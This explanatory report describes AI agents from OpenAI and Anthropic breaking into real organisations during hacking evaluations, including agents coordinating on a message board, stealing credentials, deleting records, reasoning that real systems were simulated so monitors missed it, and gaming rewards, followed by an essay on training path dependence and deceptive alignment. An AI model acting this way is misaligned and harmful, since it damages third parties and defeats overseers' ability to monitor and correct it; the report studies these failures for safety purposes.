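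In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed how AI agents communicated with one another and attacked Hugging Face. They did this for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. About 1,200 agents found a way to leave messages for one another, and they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

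Many of these agents had impossible tasks. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any of OpenAI's models, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that came up on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that some model had solved.

On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said that the agents had broken into Hugging Face to get the test's solutions. Later investigations found that agents had quickly worked out the flags, but had concluded from a published paper about the test that the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. The scorer in OpenAI's version of the test made no such check. Wijk and colleagues think the main purpose of the attack was to find out how the scorer worked. OpenAI acknowledged in its August summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), that none of this improved the agents' scores.

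The agents ran their own commands on 41 of the production workers that process datasets for Hugging Face, and took full control of at least one machine. They copied four private code repositories and some private data, and collected passwords and digital keys for the company's cloud accounts and internal messaging. They went from a single worker to administrator-level control across several groups of computers in less than 13 hours. They also used four accounts on other companies' services. Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had tampered with the models and datasets it offers to the public.

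*More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier on Security, 2026) includes a later timeline from Hugging Face that covers about 17,600 of the agents' actions over four and a half days, an average of about 160 an hour.

Some agents refused to take part. One wrote that the attack was "clearly unethical" and left the message board. Another hesitated because its instructions didn't cover real systems, but went ahead after a fellow agent posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. The willing agents gave the hesitant ones tools, stolen credentials and a reason to continue, so having many agents didn't provide the safeguard that having many people who grew up separately might.

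### Four more incidents at Anthropic

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to review its own tests. Anthropic started on 23 July and by the next day had found three incidents in 141,006 test runs (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, Anthropic, 2026). The earliest dated from April.

In each test, a model had to break into the computers of a fictional company. Anthropic stated in its instructions that the model had no internet access, but Irregular, the outside firm that provided the test environments, had left the connection open because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. As at OpenAI, the models ran without their usual safeguards against hacking.

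In one test, a fictional company had the same name as a real one. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four runs, took credentials and got into a database containing several hundred rows of production data. In a later assessment, Anthropic added that the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

In another case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in the public registry from which most Python programmers install their tools. The package stayed up for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. One of them belonged to a security company that scans new packages for malware. The model collected that company's credentials and used them to get into more of its systems.

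In the third incident, an internal research model couldn't reach its intended target. It scanned about 9,000 other targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it determined that the company was real.

In September Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, which the July review had missed. In January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into other people's systems after trying and failing to abandon its task. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from training, and found no further cases as serious as these four.

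Anthropic also changed its mind about the cause. In July it mainly blamed the faulty set-up, because the models had reason to think everything they could reach was part of an exercise. It also cautiously suggested that more advanced models might behave better, since the newest of the three models was the one that had stopped.

Its researchers then restarted the models from various points in the original runs and changed the evidence they saw. When the evidence made it clearer that the systems were real, Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The research model, which had chosen to stop in July's account, continued the attack in most of the reruns, so its earlier decision may have been luck. Anthropic now attributes the incidents partly to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever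 way lets it continue, and to recklessness.

This affects how reassuring the open connection is. A company can close a connection in an afternoon, but it's much harder to correct a model that explains away the signs that it is harming someone.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately gave Mythos 5 access to the internet, again without its safeguards against hacking. On 4 August, the Institute reported that the model had taken 19 unauthorised actions there, in 10 of 122 runs.

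### How long did it take to notice?

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer knew | When the developer told the victims | When the developer told the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 July | 21 July |
| Claude models attack three organisations | April onwards | 24 July | 27 July, though it couldn't yet reach one of them | 30 July |
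| Early Claude Opus 4.6 attacks other people's systems | January | August | August or September | September |

Most of the delay in these cases came before the developer knew about the incident. OpenAI published its first account a day after making the connection, and Anthropic took six days to report its first three incidents. But the January incident went unnoticed for about seven months. In a separate case, Australia learned on 10 September that an AI agent had entered a Medicare portal on 18 June, 84 days earlier.

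OpenAI discovered its part in the attack almost by accident. On 17 July, after reading about the intrusion, it asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether its data was safe. Two days later, agents set off an alarm by attacking OpenAI's research systems. Staff investigated the alarm and only then found credentials that Hugging Face had already reported stolen.

Hugging Face detected the intruder itself, but the first two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed nothing. They found out only because Anthropic went looking after OpenAI publicly disclosed the incident. If Hugging Face had been less watchful or OpenAI less open, those organisations might still not know.

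In the formula for damage before correction, the number of hours until somebody stopped the system was far larger than it had to be. Each of Anthropic's seven runs involved between 10 and 34 hours of active work, so somebody watching would have had plenty of time to intervene. Anthropic watched some high-risk tests as they ran, but mostly had software review a sample of transcripts afterwards.

### How much damage did they do?

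The recorded harm is stolen credentials, copied data, some deleted records and a great deal of cleanup work. Hugging Face had to rebuild the affected machines, replace its keys and call in outside investigators, and it reported the attack to the police. All of this harm is recoverable, and none of it threatened to stop AI development.

The incident could have done much more harm. By 12 July, the agents could modify Hugging Face's computing infrastructure. Most of what they did was aimed at getting a better test score. A model with the same access and a different goal could have destroyed data or inserted malicious code into software that many other companies use.

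The record also comes largely from the companies whose models did the damage. Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI, which chose the period they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report. They used AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. They took no payment but accepted about $400,000 in computing credits for their experiments. They stand by their conclusions. Their review did not cover how OpenAI handled the earlier incidents. METR has since agreed to investigate Anthropic's four incidents too, with access to transcripts from outside the period in which the incidents happened.

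### How likely is this in ordinary use?

These cases don't give a rate for ordinary use. Anthropic's first review found six bad runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. That rate could greatly understate the danger from a model that is online, because the total includes every run in which a model might have got online, whether or not it did. It could also overstate the danger for ordinary customers, who don't usually tell a model to hack into something with the model's safeguards switched off.

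OpenAI's figures are also hard to use for estimating a rate. It had launched tens of thousands of agents. If there were 20,000, the 700 that attacked Hugging Face were about 3.5 per cent of them. But the attack is closer to one event than to 700 separate ones, because the agents read the same messages and shared the same tools. If the first agent had never left a note, perhaps none of them would have attacked Hugging Face.

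Later experiments give a better idea of which factors matter. Anthropic built a simulated exercise that could be solved only by going outside the permitted targets. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 per cent of runs, and two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in about 30 per cent. These rates are for a situation that encourages such actions. OpenAI found in preliminary experiments that running ExploitGym with the instructions and software that surround its models in ChatGPT could reduce the tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold.

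This large reduction suggests that released models are considerably safer for the public than models in testing are for other people on the internet. The reduction would still be offset if customers gave the models a hundred times as many tasks of this kind.

### Did the developers learn from their failures?

OpenAI had many small failures to learn from before July. Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) that the company missed several of them and failed to act on others.

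On 26 May, agents created files on Hugging Face using strangers' login tokens that they had found on the internet. Around the same time, an OpenAI team noticed agents using a message board and getting onto the internet when they shouldn't. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run misusing an internal software store. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

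On 4 July the agents' activity crashed the software store. Staff found that agents had gained administrator-level control of it, so they rebuilt it and closed the routes they knew about. Tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were on the internet again at 12:06 a.m. on 8 July.

OpenAI noticed a fault, repaired it and restarted, but the repair lasted about a day. One reason is that the leaders who handled the July crash didn't know about the message board, though staff had seen it in May and June. Another is that OpenAI repaired the software store but not the research model, which had trained during the weeks when the message board and the internet connection were available. OpenAI later found that, over one of the training runs behind the model, agents had probed their surroundings in forbidden ways more and more often, and that training had sometimes rewarded them for it. When staff rebuilt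 the store, the agents looked for another way to do the same thing.

The attack on Hugging Face got a much stronger response. On 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model and the models derived from it. On 18 August it announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, while work on products continued. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 26 August. Experts told Fortune (2026) that the computing for the investigation alone had probably cost between $4 million and $15 million.

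OpenAI now requires automatic monitoring of its more capable models' written reasoning whenever those models use tools in training or tests. If the monitor raises a severe alarm, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. In June, the burden of proof had been on whoever wanted to stop the run.

Concerns about OpenAI's next model, Astra, also caused part of the slowdown. In an August post on the pace of development, OpenAI said many training and testing jobs for Astra remained paused because the model might have a critical level of hacking ability and therefore needed stricter security. OpenAI might have held back some of that work even if nobody had attacked Hugging Face.

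Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that Anthropic was the second of the leading developers to reveal such a pause. Anthropic suspended outside hacking tests of unreleased models and, for several weeks, the riskier parts of their reinforcement learning. Most of this work had resumed by 31 August, when Anthropic published *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). By then it had added software that blocks any attempt to leave a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. It had also asked outside testers to check that each environment is sealed, that the task has a solution, and that the instructions specify what the model may not touch.

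Anthropic's biggest efforts came before it had discovered these incidents. In April it stopped changing its training environments for about a month to overhaul them, and flagged more than a tenth of them for faults. It also moved about 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy. This was a serious investment, but it didn't cover the outside tests in which Claude models were then breaking into real companies, and it evidently didn't lead Anthropic to look for problems there.

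A better example of learning from a small failure came in February, when Anthropic noticed that a model in training, Claude Mythos Preview, was gaming its rewards, for instance by adding excessive disclaimers to earn credit for honesty. Anthropic went back to a copy saved before the behaviour appeared, losing three days of training, and changed the environments that had encouraged it. This worked because somebody noticed within days, knew roughly what had caused the problem and could undo it, none of which was true of the January break-in.

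It is too early to credit the newer safeguards with much. OpenAI calculates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But it had improved the monitor using what it learned from that attack, so the result is weak evidence that the monitor would catch a different one. Anthropic also tested its new monitors on the earlier incidents. The monitors that block actions as they happen caught the behaviour reliably, but those that read a model's reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model kept writing that its surroundings were simulated and the monitor accepted this.

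Learning from a failure also requires finding its cause. Anthropic suspects that models learn recklessness partly from training tasks that reward cheating. To test this, it trained an existing model on 80 tasks that models could cheat on. In simulations, the resulting model broke out of its test environment and attacked other companies to a degree that the original model did not. Another AI model simulated the outside world, so the experiment can't show how often this would happen in reality. Anthropic also looked for the origin of Mythos 5's biased reasoning but couldn't find a single one.

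METR wants independent investigators to trace such behaviour to the training that produced it and to judge whether the developer's fix would work. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder; OpenAI paused training for two weeks.

The evidence supports the view that developers learn from early failures, but it also fits the suggestion that they learn more from larger ones, which is less reassuring. OpenAI learned little from the failures of May and June, which were small and did little damage. It changed its practices after its agents had broken into another company and the whole industry knew about it. OpenAI itself calls the attack a "warning shot". One of METR's investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, agreed, but warned that it might be the last one we get.

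## Why might the order of training decide which model results?

OpenAI's research model trained for weeks while it could reach the message board and the internet. How much those weeks mattered depends on whether later training would have produced a similar model anyway. The theory of how neural networks learn gives reasons to think it would and reasons to think it wouldn't.

### High and low path dependence

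In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger explains how path dependence affects what one must know to predict a trained model. If path dependence is high, similar runs can end in very different models, so one has to follow the run and ask what the model learns first, what it must already know to learn each new skill, and how much each change lowers the loss. If path dependence is low, one needs to know only the data and the training process's biases, meaning its tendency to produce some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well.

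Such a bias can be very consistent. In one of Hubinger's examples, a network learns to tell a blue shape of one kind from a red shape of another. Colour and shape always go together in training, so the network could rely on either. Hubinger says that when somebody swaps the colours, the network always classifies by colour.

He treats high and low path dependence as two ends of a range. He also allows for mixtures, such as a process in which every run reaches the same result and the early stages show what it will be.

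### A model with two weights

A very small model can show both kinds of behaviour. It takes two numbers, x1 and x2, and answers with

w1·x1 + w2·x2

Both weights start at 0. One developer first trains the model on the input (1, 0), for which the correct answer is 1. Only w1 affects the answer, so the weights become (1, 0). Another developer starts with the input (0, 1), for which the correct answer is also 1, and gets the weights (0, 1).

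Both developers then train on the input (1, 1), for which the correct answer is also 1. Both models already give that answer. With squared error as the loss, the slope for either weight is

2(w1 + w2 − 1) = 0

so gradient descent changes nothing, however long it runs. Yet on the input (1, 0), the first model answers 1 and the second answers 0. The cow-and-grass model described earlier kept a difference that came from its starting weights. Here the starting weights are identical, and the difference comes from the first lesson.

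Developers often add weight decay, which pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each step. Suppose it shrinks both weights by a thousandth of their value each time. The slope of the loss is the same for both weights, so it can't affect the difference between them, but weight decay multiplies that difference by 0.999 at every step.

| Steps of training on (1, 1) | First model's answer to (1, 0) | Second model's answer to (1, 0) |
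|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 100 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 1,000 | 0.68 | 0.31 |
| 5,000 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The loss stays close to zero throughout, so a developer who watched only the loss would miss the change. Weight decay moves the models towards the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights, which is an even split. The two models converge given enough steps, but they still differ if the developer stops after 1,000. The solution they converge on is not necessarily better. If the correct answer to (1, 0) is 1, the first model was right until weight decay changed its answer.

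The order of the same examples can matter too. Suppose a developer uses no weight decay and trains the model fully on (1, 0) and then on (1, 1), where the correct answer to both is 1. The weights go to (1, 0) and stay there. In the opposite order, they go to (0.5, 0.5) and then to (1, 0.5), which gives the wrong answer of 1.5 on (1, 1). If the developer keeps alternating between the examples, w2 halves with every round and the weights approach (1, 0). Only one pair of weights fits both examples, so repetition removes the effect of the order. A developer who trains in stages and never returns to the first stage's data doesn't get this correction.

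In real training runs, what happened earlier also affects later training in ways that this model leaves out. Sevetlidis and Pavlidis survey many of them in *Training Memory in Deep Neural Networks* (2026). For example, training software often uses a running average of recent slopes to decide which way to move the weights. If the average keeps nine tenths of its old value at each step, a slope loses half its influence in about seven steps. The model a developer starts post-training from can affect the results for many thousands of steps. They find that researchers have no standard way to measure how much any of this matters, and that published reports often don't specify the order of the data or what carried over between stages.

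### Eight properties that may not go together

*Path dependence in ML inductive biases* (Hebbar and Hubinger, 2022) lists eight things that "path dependence" covers, which researchers could test separately. The paper uses "circuit" for a part of a network that does an identifiable job, such as putting a capital letter at the start of a sentence.

| Property | What researchers would see if path dependence were high |
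|---|---|
| Variance across runs | Models trained with different seeds behave differently |
| Sensitivity to the set-up | Laboratories with slightly different settings get different models |
| Distinct clusters | Finished models fall into a few separate types |
| Stability of clusters | A model nudged slightly away from its type returns to it |
| Predictive power midway | A half-trained model shows what the finished one will be like |
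| Sensitivity to early intervention | A few special examples early in training change the finished model |
| Survival of circuits | Circuits that form early still do the same job at the end |
| No simple formula for the bias | Predicting the result means working through training stage by stage |

Hebbar and Hubinger suspect that these properties go together but say they have no proof. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, a report on whether models will behave well in training in order to gain power later, objects to grouping them. He asks separately whether a different random start would give an importantly different model, whether slightly different settings would, and whether it matters that gradient descent has to build a model bit by bit, when some other procedure might jump straight to the finished one.

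The two-weight model supports his objection. If it starts at (0, 0) and trains only on (1, 1), it ends at (0.5, 0.5) every time, so the variance across runs is zero. But a single early lesson on (1, 0) changes the finished model. A developer who trained a hundred models from different seeds and found them all alike would have learned little about the effect of an early change to the data.

Early signs can also wrongly suggest path dependence. Hebbar and Hubinger describe a network in which the first features to form decide which of two circuits comes next. Late in training, a more powerful circuit replaces whichever one formed, so runs that had looked path-dependent end up with the same circuit. Any good property that depended on the earlier circuit then disappears.

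### The argument from high dimension

The best-known argument for low path dependence starts with the number of weights in a large network. Gradient descent gets stuck in a shallow valley only where the loss rises in every direction. Suppose that where the slope is zero, each independent direction is equally likely to curve up or down. With two directions, the chance that both curve up is one in four, and with a hundred it is less than one in 10³⁰. Real loss surfaces aren't random in this way, but the calculation suggests why a large network needn't get stuck in a valley where the loss is high.

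A model with many weights also has many solutions. For the example (1, 1), the solutions form a line containing every pair of weights that adds up to 1, because one equation can't determine two unknowns. If a network with a million weights has to get 10,000 numbers exactly right, there are typically 990,000 independent directions in which its weights can change slightly while keeping those numbers right.

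If all these solutions are connected, training can keep moving the weights between them after the loss has stopped falling. Any slight but steady tendency, such as weight decay, will then carry the weights from one solution to the next until they reach the one it favours, whichever solution they reached first. In Hubinger's version, training can reach all the solutions with the lowest loss and settles on the simplest, so the route affects only how long this takes.

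The two-weight model with weight decay does this. The argument applies to large networks only if their solutions are connected and training moves along those connections in the time available.

### Are the solutions connected?

Two groups of researchers found in 2018 that minima reached from different random starts are connected by paths along which the loss stays low, at least for networks that classify small photographs. A minimum here is a set of weights at which training has settled because no small change lowers the loss. Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues (2018), in *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, trained pairs of networks from different random starts and first tried a straight line from one set of weights to the other. Halfway along it, one type of network got 90 per cent of test photographs wrong, no better than guessing among the ten categories. The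 researchers then let the line bend once and used gradient descent to find the best place for the bend. The error stayed nearly constant along the bent line.

Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues (2018), in *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape*, found such paths by a different method. They placed a chain of intermediate networks between two minima, adjusted each one to lower its loss, and added more wherever the loss between neighbours was still high. For one typical network, the average loss was 0.016 at the minima and 0.032 at the highest point of the path, while an untrained network has a loss of about 2.3. The barriers were larger in the smallest networks and almost vanished in wide, deep ones.

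One explanation for how a network can move between equally good solutions without its loss rising is spare capacity. Suppose two neurons in a small network, Alice and Bob, do different jobs. The network would work equally well if they swapped jobs, but it would make mistakes partway through a direct swap. A third neuron, Charlie, makes a safe swap possible. Charlie first copies Bob, and the network switches from using Bob's output to using Charlie's. Bob can then take over Alice's job without affecting anything, after which Alice takes over from Charlie, who is no longer needed. The loss never rises during these steps, and a large network has many spare neurons that could fill Charlie's role.

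Later work extended the finding. Gotmare and colleagues (2018), in *Using Mode Connectivity for Loss Landscape Analysis*, connected networks trained under different schemes as well as from different starts. Benton, Maddox and colleagues (2021), in *Loss Surface Simplexes for Mode Connecting Volumes and Fast Ensembling*, found many-dimensional regions of low loss that join several independently trained networks. *Loss Patterns of Neural Networks* (2019) credits Nguyen with proving that, under "very mild assumptions", all the weights with a loss below any chosen level form one connected region.

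But models along a path of equal loss can behave differently. In the two-weight model, a straight line of zero loss runs from (1, 0) to (0, 1), and along it the output for the input (1, 0) changes from 1 to 0. Large networks change along their paths too. When Draxler and colleagues compared the photographs that two of their connected deep networks misclassified, the overlap never exceeded 70 per cent. Garipov and colleagues averaged the predictions of a network at one end of a path with those of a network about two fifths of the way along. This reduced errors as much as averaging the two ends, so the networks must have been making different mistakes.

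The discovery of connected minima therefore removes one objection to the argument from high dimension, namely that barriers would keep the solutions apart. If anything, it shows that many different models can have the same loss, not that training always ends at the same solution.

### Would random weights give the same models?

A more direct test of whether gradient descent's gradual process affects the resulting model is to compare trained networks with networks that have no training history. In principle, one could get such networks by setting a network's weights at random many times and keeping only the versions that get every training example right. If trained networks are like these, their training history doesn't affect the result.

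Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) made this comparison in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* In their main experiment, they trained a small network a million times to classify handwritten digits as odd or even, starting from new random weights each time. Each run used the same 10,000 training images and stopped once the network classified them all correctly. The researchers then recorded how the network labelled 100 new images, which have 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible sets of labels. Random weights would almost never fit all 10,000 training images, so the researchers estimated the results of random sampling with a mathematical approximation that is exact for infinitely wide networks.

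The same few dozen label sets made up 90 per cent of the outcomes for both methods. Their frequencies under the two methods typically agreed to within a factor of ten, which is close given that there are 10³⁰ possible label sets. On average, the trained networks mislabelled 1.88 per cent of the new images, and random sampling 1.61 per cent. The agreement also held fairly well for other small networks that sorted film reviews or pictures of clothes into two groups.

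This is the best experimental evidence for low path dependence in Carlsmith's third sense, since training behaved almost as though it could jump straight to the finished model. As he points out, the random start can still make a difference when path dependence is low in this sense. Different seeds in this experiment produced a few tens of common outcomes. The result predicts how often each outcome occurs, but not which one a particular run will reach.

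Agreement to within a factor of ten also leaves room for differences that matter to safety. If one randomly sampled network in 10,000 had some dangerous habit, one trained network in 1,000 could have it. Mingard and colleagues found small but measurable differences between training methods, and call the agreement a first approximation. Most importantly, every run used one fixed set of data from start to finish, so the experiment can't show what happens when a developer trains a model on one kind of data and then on another, as every maker of language models does.

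### Sudden changes late in training

In some experiments, a network first memorises its training examples and does badly on new ones. Then, long after its training error has reached zero, it learns the general rule. Researchers call this grokking, and first noticed it in networks learning modular addition, in which three hours after eleven o'clock is two o'clock. Hubinger takes grokking as evidence for low path dependence, because the network ends with exactly the right method and what it did before that seems to make no difference. The two-weight model does something similar on a small scale when its answers keep changing for thousands of steps while its loss is almost zero.

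Another late change supports the same conclusion. In the comments on Hebbar and Hubinger's post, a researcher describes language models that suddenly form "induction heads", circuits that help them continue a pattern from earlier in the text. These heads formed consistently across a range of model sizes and at around the same point in training, although the timing was sensitive to one detail of the design.

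Carlsmith isn't persuaded by grokking as evidence that the route doesn't matter. Every training run on modular addition might settle on the same method because it is the only one that gradient descent can build in small steps. A procedure that could skip those steps might have found a different one. Modular addition also has a single correct rule for a network to discover, and it is much less clear that there is only one way to be a helpful assistant.

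Even when two training routes lead to the same solution, the model may retain some trace of the route it took. *Same features, different encodings*, a 2025 conference abstract, compares grokking with steady learning on three simple tasks. The networks learned the same features by either route but encoded them differently.

### Why training may not take the path

A path between two solutions is no use if training never follows it. Di Carlo, Goddard and Schwab (2025), in *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, explain why training usually stays near the minimum it first reaches. Picture a valley with a level floor and walls that are steeper in the middle of the valley than at its ends. Let the loss be

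L = ½ g(y) x²

where y is the position along the valley, x is the distance from the centre line, and g(y) measures how steep the walls are. On the centre line the loss is zero everywhere, so nothing pushes the weights either way along the valley.

But each training step uses only a small batch of examples, which makes the steps noisy. The noise keeps knocking the weights a little way up the walls. The average of x² is T/g(y), where T measures the amount of noise. From a point on a wall, the way down leads partly back to the centre line and partly towards the end of the valley, where the walls are gentler. On average, this gives a push along the valley proportional to

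−T × g′(y) / g(y)

where g′(y) is the rate at which the walls get steeper. The noise therefore drives the weights towards the ends, even though the floor is perfectly level. Without noise, the push disappears.

Having many dimensions makes this worse, even though it also supplies the paths. In the toy model, if the walls are twice as steep at some point, the weights spend less time there by a factor of √2. If the walls are twice as steep in 100 directions at once, the factor is 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, which can make it almost impossible to get past the middle of a path.

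Di Carlo and colleagues found this pattern in networks that classify photographs. The loss stayed low along the connecting paths, but the surface was more sharply curved between the ends than at them. When they placed a network partway along a path and trained it from there, it drifted back towards the nearest end, even where the loss was slightly higher there. Smaller batches and larger steps, which both add noise, made it drift faster. The researchers had to confine the network to the path, because ordinary training moved it off the path. The experiment therefore explains why networks don't cross by these paths, but it doesn't rule out other routes.

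In another experiment, pairs of networks shared the first part of their training and then trained separately. When the shared part was long enough, there was no barrier of high loss between the two finished networks, but the barrier caused by curvature took a longer shared start to disappear. Where a network ends up therefore depends partly on its training before the split.

Early learning can also remove the push to learn anything else. In the two-weight model, the push on w2 is proportional to the remaining error, so w2 gets no push once w1 accounts for the whole answer. With the loss that language models use, the push never quite reaches zero. If a model choosing between two answers gives the right one a probability of p, the push is proportional to 1 − p, so it is 500 times weaker at p = 0.999 than at p = 0.5. A better method of reaching the same answer may then develop extremely slowly,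 or not at all before training stops. Varied data reduce the problem, because any example on which the early method fails still produces a strong push towards a better one.

Some solutions may not be reachable in small improving steps. Hebbar and Hubinger mention features whose parts are useless until all of them are in place. Carlsmith compares training to evolution, which seems to have had trouble producing wheels, though he concedes that wheels might not be much use to most animals. Evolution also works in a space with very many dimensions, so having many dimensions evidently doesn't guarantee a path to every good design.

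### When a model's behaviour shapes its data

Nearly all the evidence for low path dependence comes from networks that learn from a fixed set of examples. Pretraining is like this, because the next word in a document is the same whatever the model predicts. In reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own attempts, so a habit it forms early affects what it learns later.

Suppose a model can do a task in two ways. Method A earns a reward of 0.5 and method B earns 1. If the model uses method B with probability p, training that follows the slope of the average reward raises its preference for B (measured by the logarithm of the odds) at a rate proportional to

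p(1 − p) × (1 − 0.5)

When p is one half, this is 0.125. When p is one in a thousand, it is about 0.0005, which is 250 times slower. The slope still points towards the better method, so both models would learn to use it in the very long run. But in a batch of 100 attempts, the model with the early habit has a 90 per cent chance of never trying method B, in which case the batch contains no evidence that B is better.

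A habit that formed for trivial reasons may last until training ends unless developers lengthen the run or encourage other methods. The forbidden probing by OpenAI's research model may have grown this way, since each rewarded attempt would have made further attempts more likely.

Carlsmith tentatively thinks that reinforcement learning also currently puts less pressure on a model than pretraining does to find the best possible behaviour. He calls the room this leaves "slack", and contrasts a firm that sacks anybody who falls behind with one where people can drink martinis at lunch as long as they sometimes bring in some money. The more slack there is, the more kinds of model training can produce, and the more the route can affect which one results.

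### What developers should expect

Hubinger leaned slightly towards low path dependence in 2022, though he thought both high and low path dependence were real possibilities. A year later, Carlsmith looked at much the same experiments and guessed that the path matters. As evidence for high path dependence, Hubinger cites the finding that copies of BERT, a language model from Google, sometimes generalised quite differently after further training on identical data. Carlsmith replies that the random starting point could explain this, and that its effect is a separate question from whether a model has to develop step by step. He gives more weight to signs that the order of tasks affects how well a model performs. He also thinks it natural to assume that the steps matter, since gradient descent works in steps.

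Carlsmith seems to have the better case for models that developers train in stages. The experiments on the other side kept the data fixed and mostly used small networks with simple tasks. Low path dependence is also much harder to establish. A reader of Hebbar and Hubinger's post observed that it requires showing that two models behave alike on practically every input, whereas a single important difference is enough to show that the route mattered. The same reader doubted that one answer would hold for all training processes. If some are more path-dependent than others, developers may be able to choose between them.

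Path dependence affects how much a developer can learn from checking a model early. Hebbar and Hubinger imagine a test that can confirm a model is answering honestly, but only while the model is still fairly simple. If path dependence is high, a model that passes will probably stay honest as it gets more capable, and a correction made at that stage will probably last. If it is low, a late reorganisation may replace the circuits the test examined, so the developer needs a test that works on the finished model.

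Path dependence also affects whether one laboratory's success carries over to another. Suppose ten laboratories train similar models, using a method with a 10 per cent chance of producing a dangerous one. If small differences in procedure make the results independent, the chance that at least one laboratory gets a dangerous model is 65 per cent. If every laboratory gets essentially the same model, the chance is only 10 per cent, but if that model is dangerous, all ten laboratories have it. When path dependence is high, a laboratory may have to copy another's training procedure very exactly to get the same safe result. Hebbar and Hubinger add that careless copying might be less dangerous if it also made the model less capable, since the laboratory would then notice that something had gone wrong.

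Carlsmith thinks a model that fakes good behaviour is more likely if the path matters. Such a model has to spend effort on working out when to pretend, so in a direct comparison he expects training to favour a model without hidden aims. A deceptive model is most likely to result if it acquires a suitable goal early and then does well enough in training that nothing removes that goal. A developer could try to prevent this by testing and correcting the model's goals before it understands that it is in training, when it has no reason to pretend. But nobody knows exactly when a model works this out, and one that has read much of the internet already knows a lot about how developers train models, so there may be little time to act.

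## How different are models trained by different routes?

Researchers can measure the effect of a route by training a model several times with one thing changed, such as the random seed, a single weight or the order of the tasks. How different the finished models look depends on what they compare. Two models can score within a percentage point of each other on an ordinary test and still treat a class of unfamiliar sentences in opposite ways.

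### The same score from different rules

In the best-known example, *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT 100 separate times, each time starting from the same pretrained model. Fine-tuning means training a model further on one narrow task, which here was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The runs used the same examples and differed only in the order of those examples and the starting weights of a small classifier added on top of BERT.

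On new sentence pairs like those in training, all 100 models scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent. On average, two models gave the same label to 93.1 per cent of the pairs. Each model was wrong about 16 per cent of the time, so two models with no mistakes in common would have disagreed on about 32 per cent. The actual models disagreed on only 6.9 per cent, so on average two models must have shared more than three quarters of their mistakes.

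McCoy and colleagues then used a test designed to expose shortcuts. A model can do well in training by assuming that one sentence implies another whenever it contains all the other's words. This assumption fails when the subject and object are swapped, since "The nurse called the driver" doesn't imply "The driver called the nurse". On these examples, the 100 models' accuracy ranged from 0 to 66 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

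A model could evidently fit the training examples with either the shortcut or a rule that used some grammar, just as it could identify the cows in the photographs by either their shape or the grass. Small random differences in the order of the examples and in the starting weights then determined how much each model relied on the shortcut. But the models were reasonably consistent with one another on five of the test's six main categories, so unfamiliar inputs don't always reveal differences.

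*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a follow-up in which Juneja and colleagues found that the models using grammar and the models using the shortcut lay in separate low-loss regions. This looks like the "distinct clusters" in Hebbar and Hubinger's list of properties.

Some differences in score between runs come from the limited set of test examples rather than the models. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) reports the results of fine-tuning two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each to recognise paraphrases. The smaller model's error rate had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points between runs, but an estimated 0.21 if the supply of test examples were unlimited. For the larger model the figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so nearly all of its variation came from differences between the trained models. Chance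 in the choice of test examples can't explain McCoy and colleagues' result either, because even on a test of only a hundred examples, it would typically move the score of a model that is right half the time by about five percentage points.

### How early do the routes part?

In *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020) investigated when in training a network's final basin, or region of low loss, is decided. They trained a network to classify small photographs, paused, and made two copies. Each copy continued training with its own random order of examples. At the end, they drew a straight line between the two sets of weights and measured the error along it. If the error stayed low, they counted the copies as in the same basin.

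Copies of a network that separated at the very start of training ended in different basins, but those that separated after two or three passes through the data, out of 160 or 200, ended in the same one. Fort and colleagues put the point after which copies end in the same basin between 1 and 10 per cent of the way through training for all the networks they tried.

A basin in this sense is narrower than the valleys discussed earlier, because a bent path of low loss may connect two basins. Networks in the same basin can still differ. Copies that separated late classified some test photographs differently, although they differed less than copies in different basins did.

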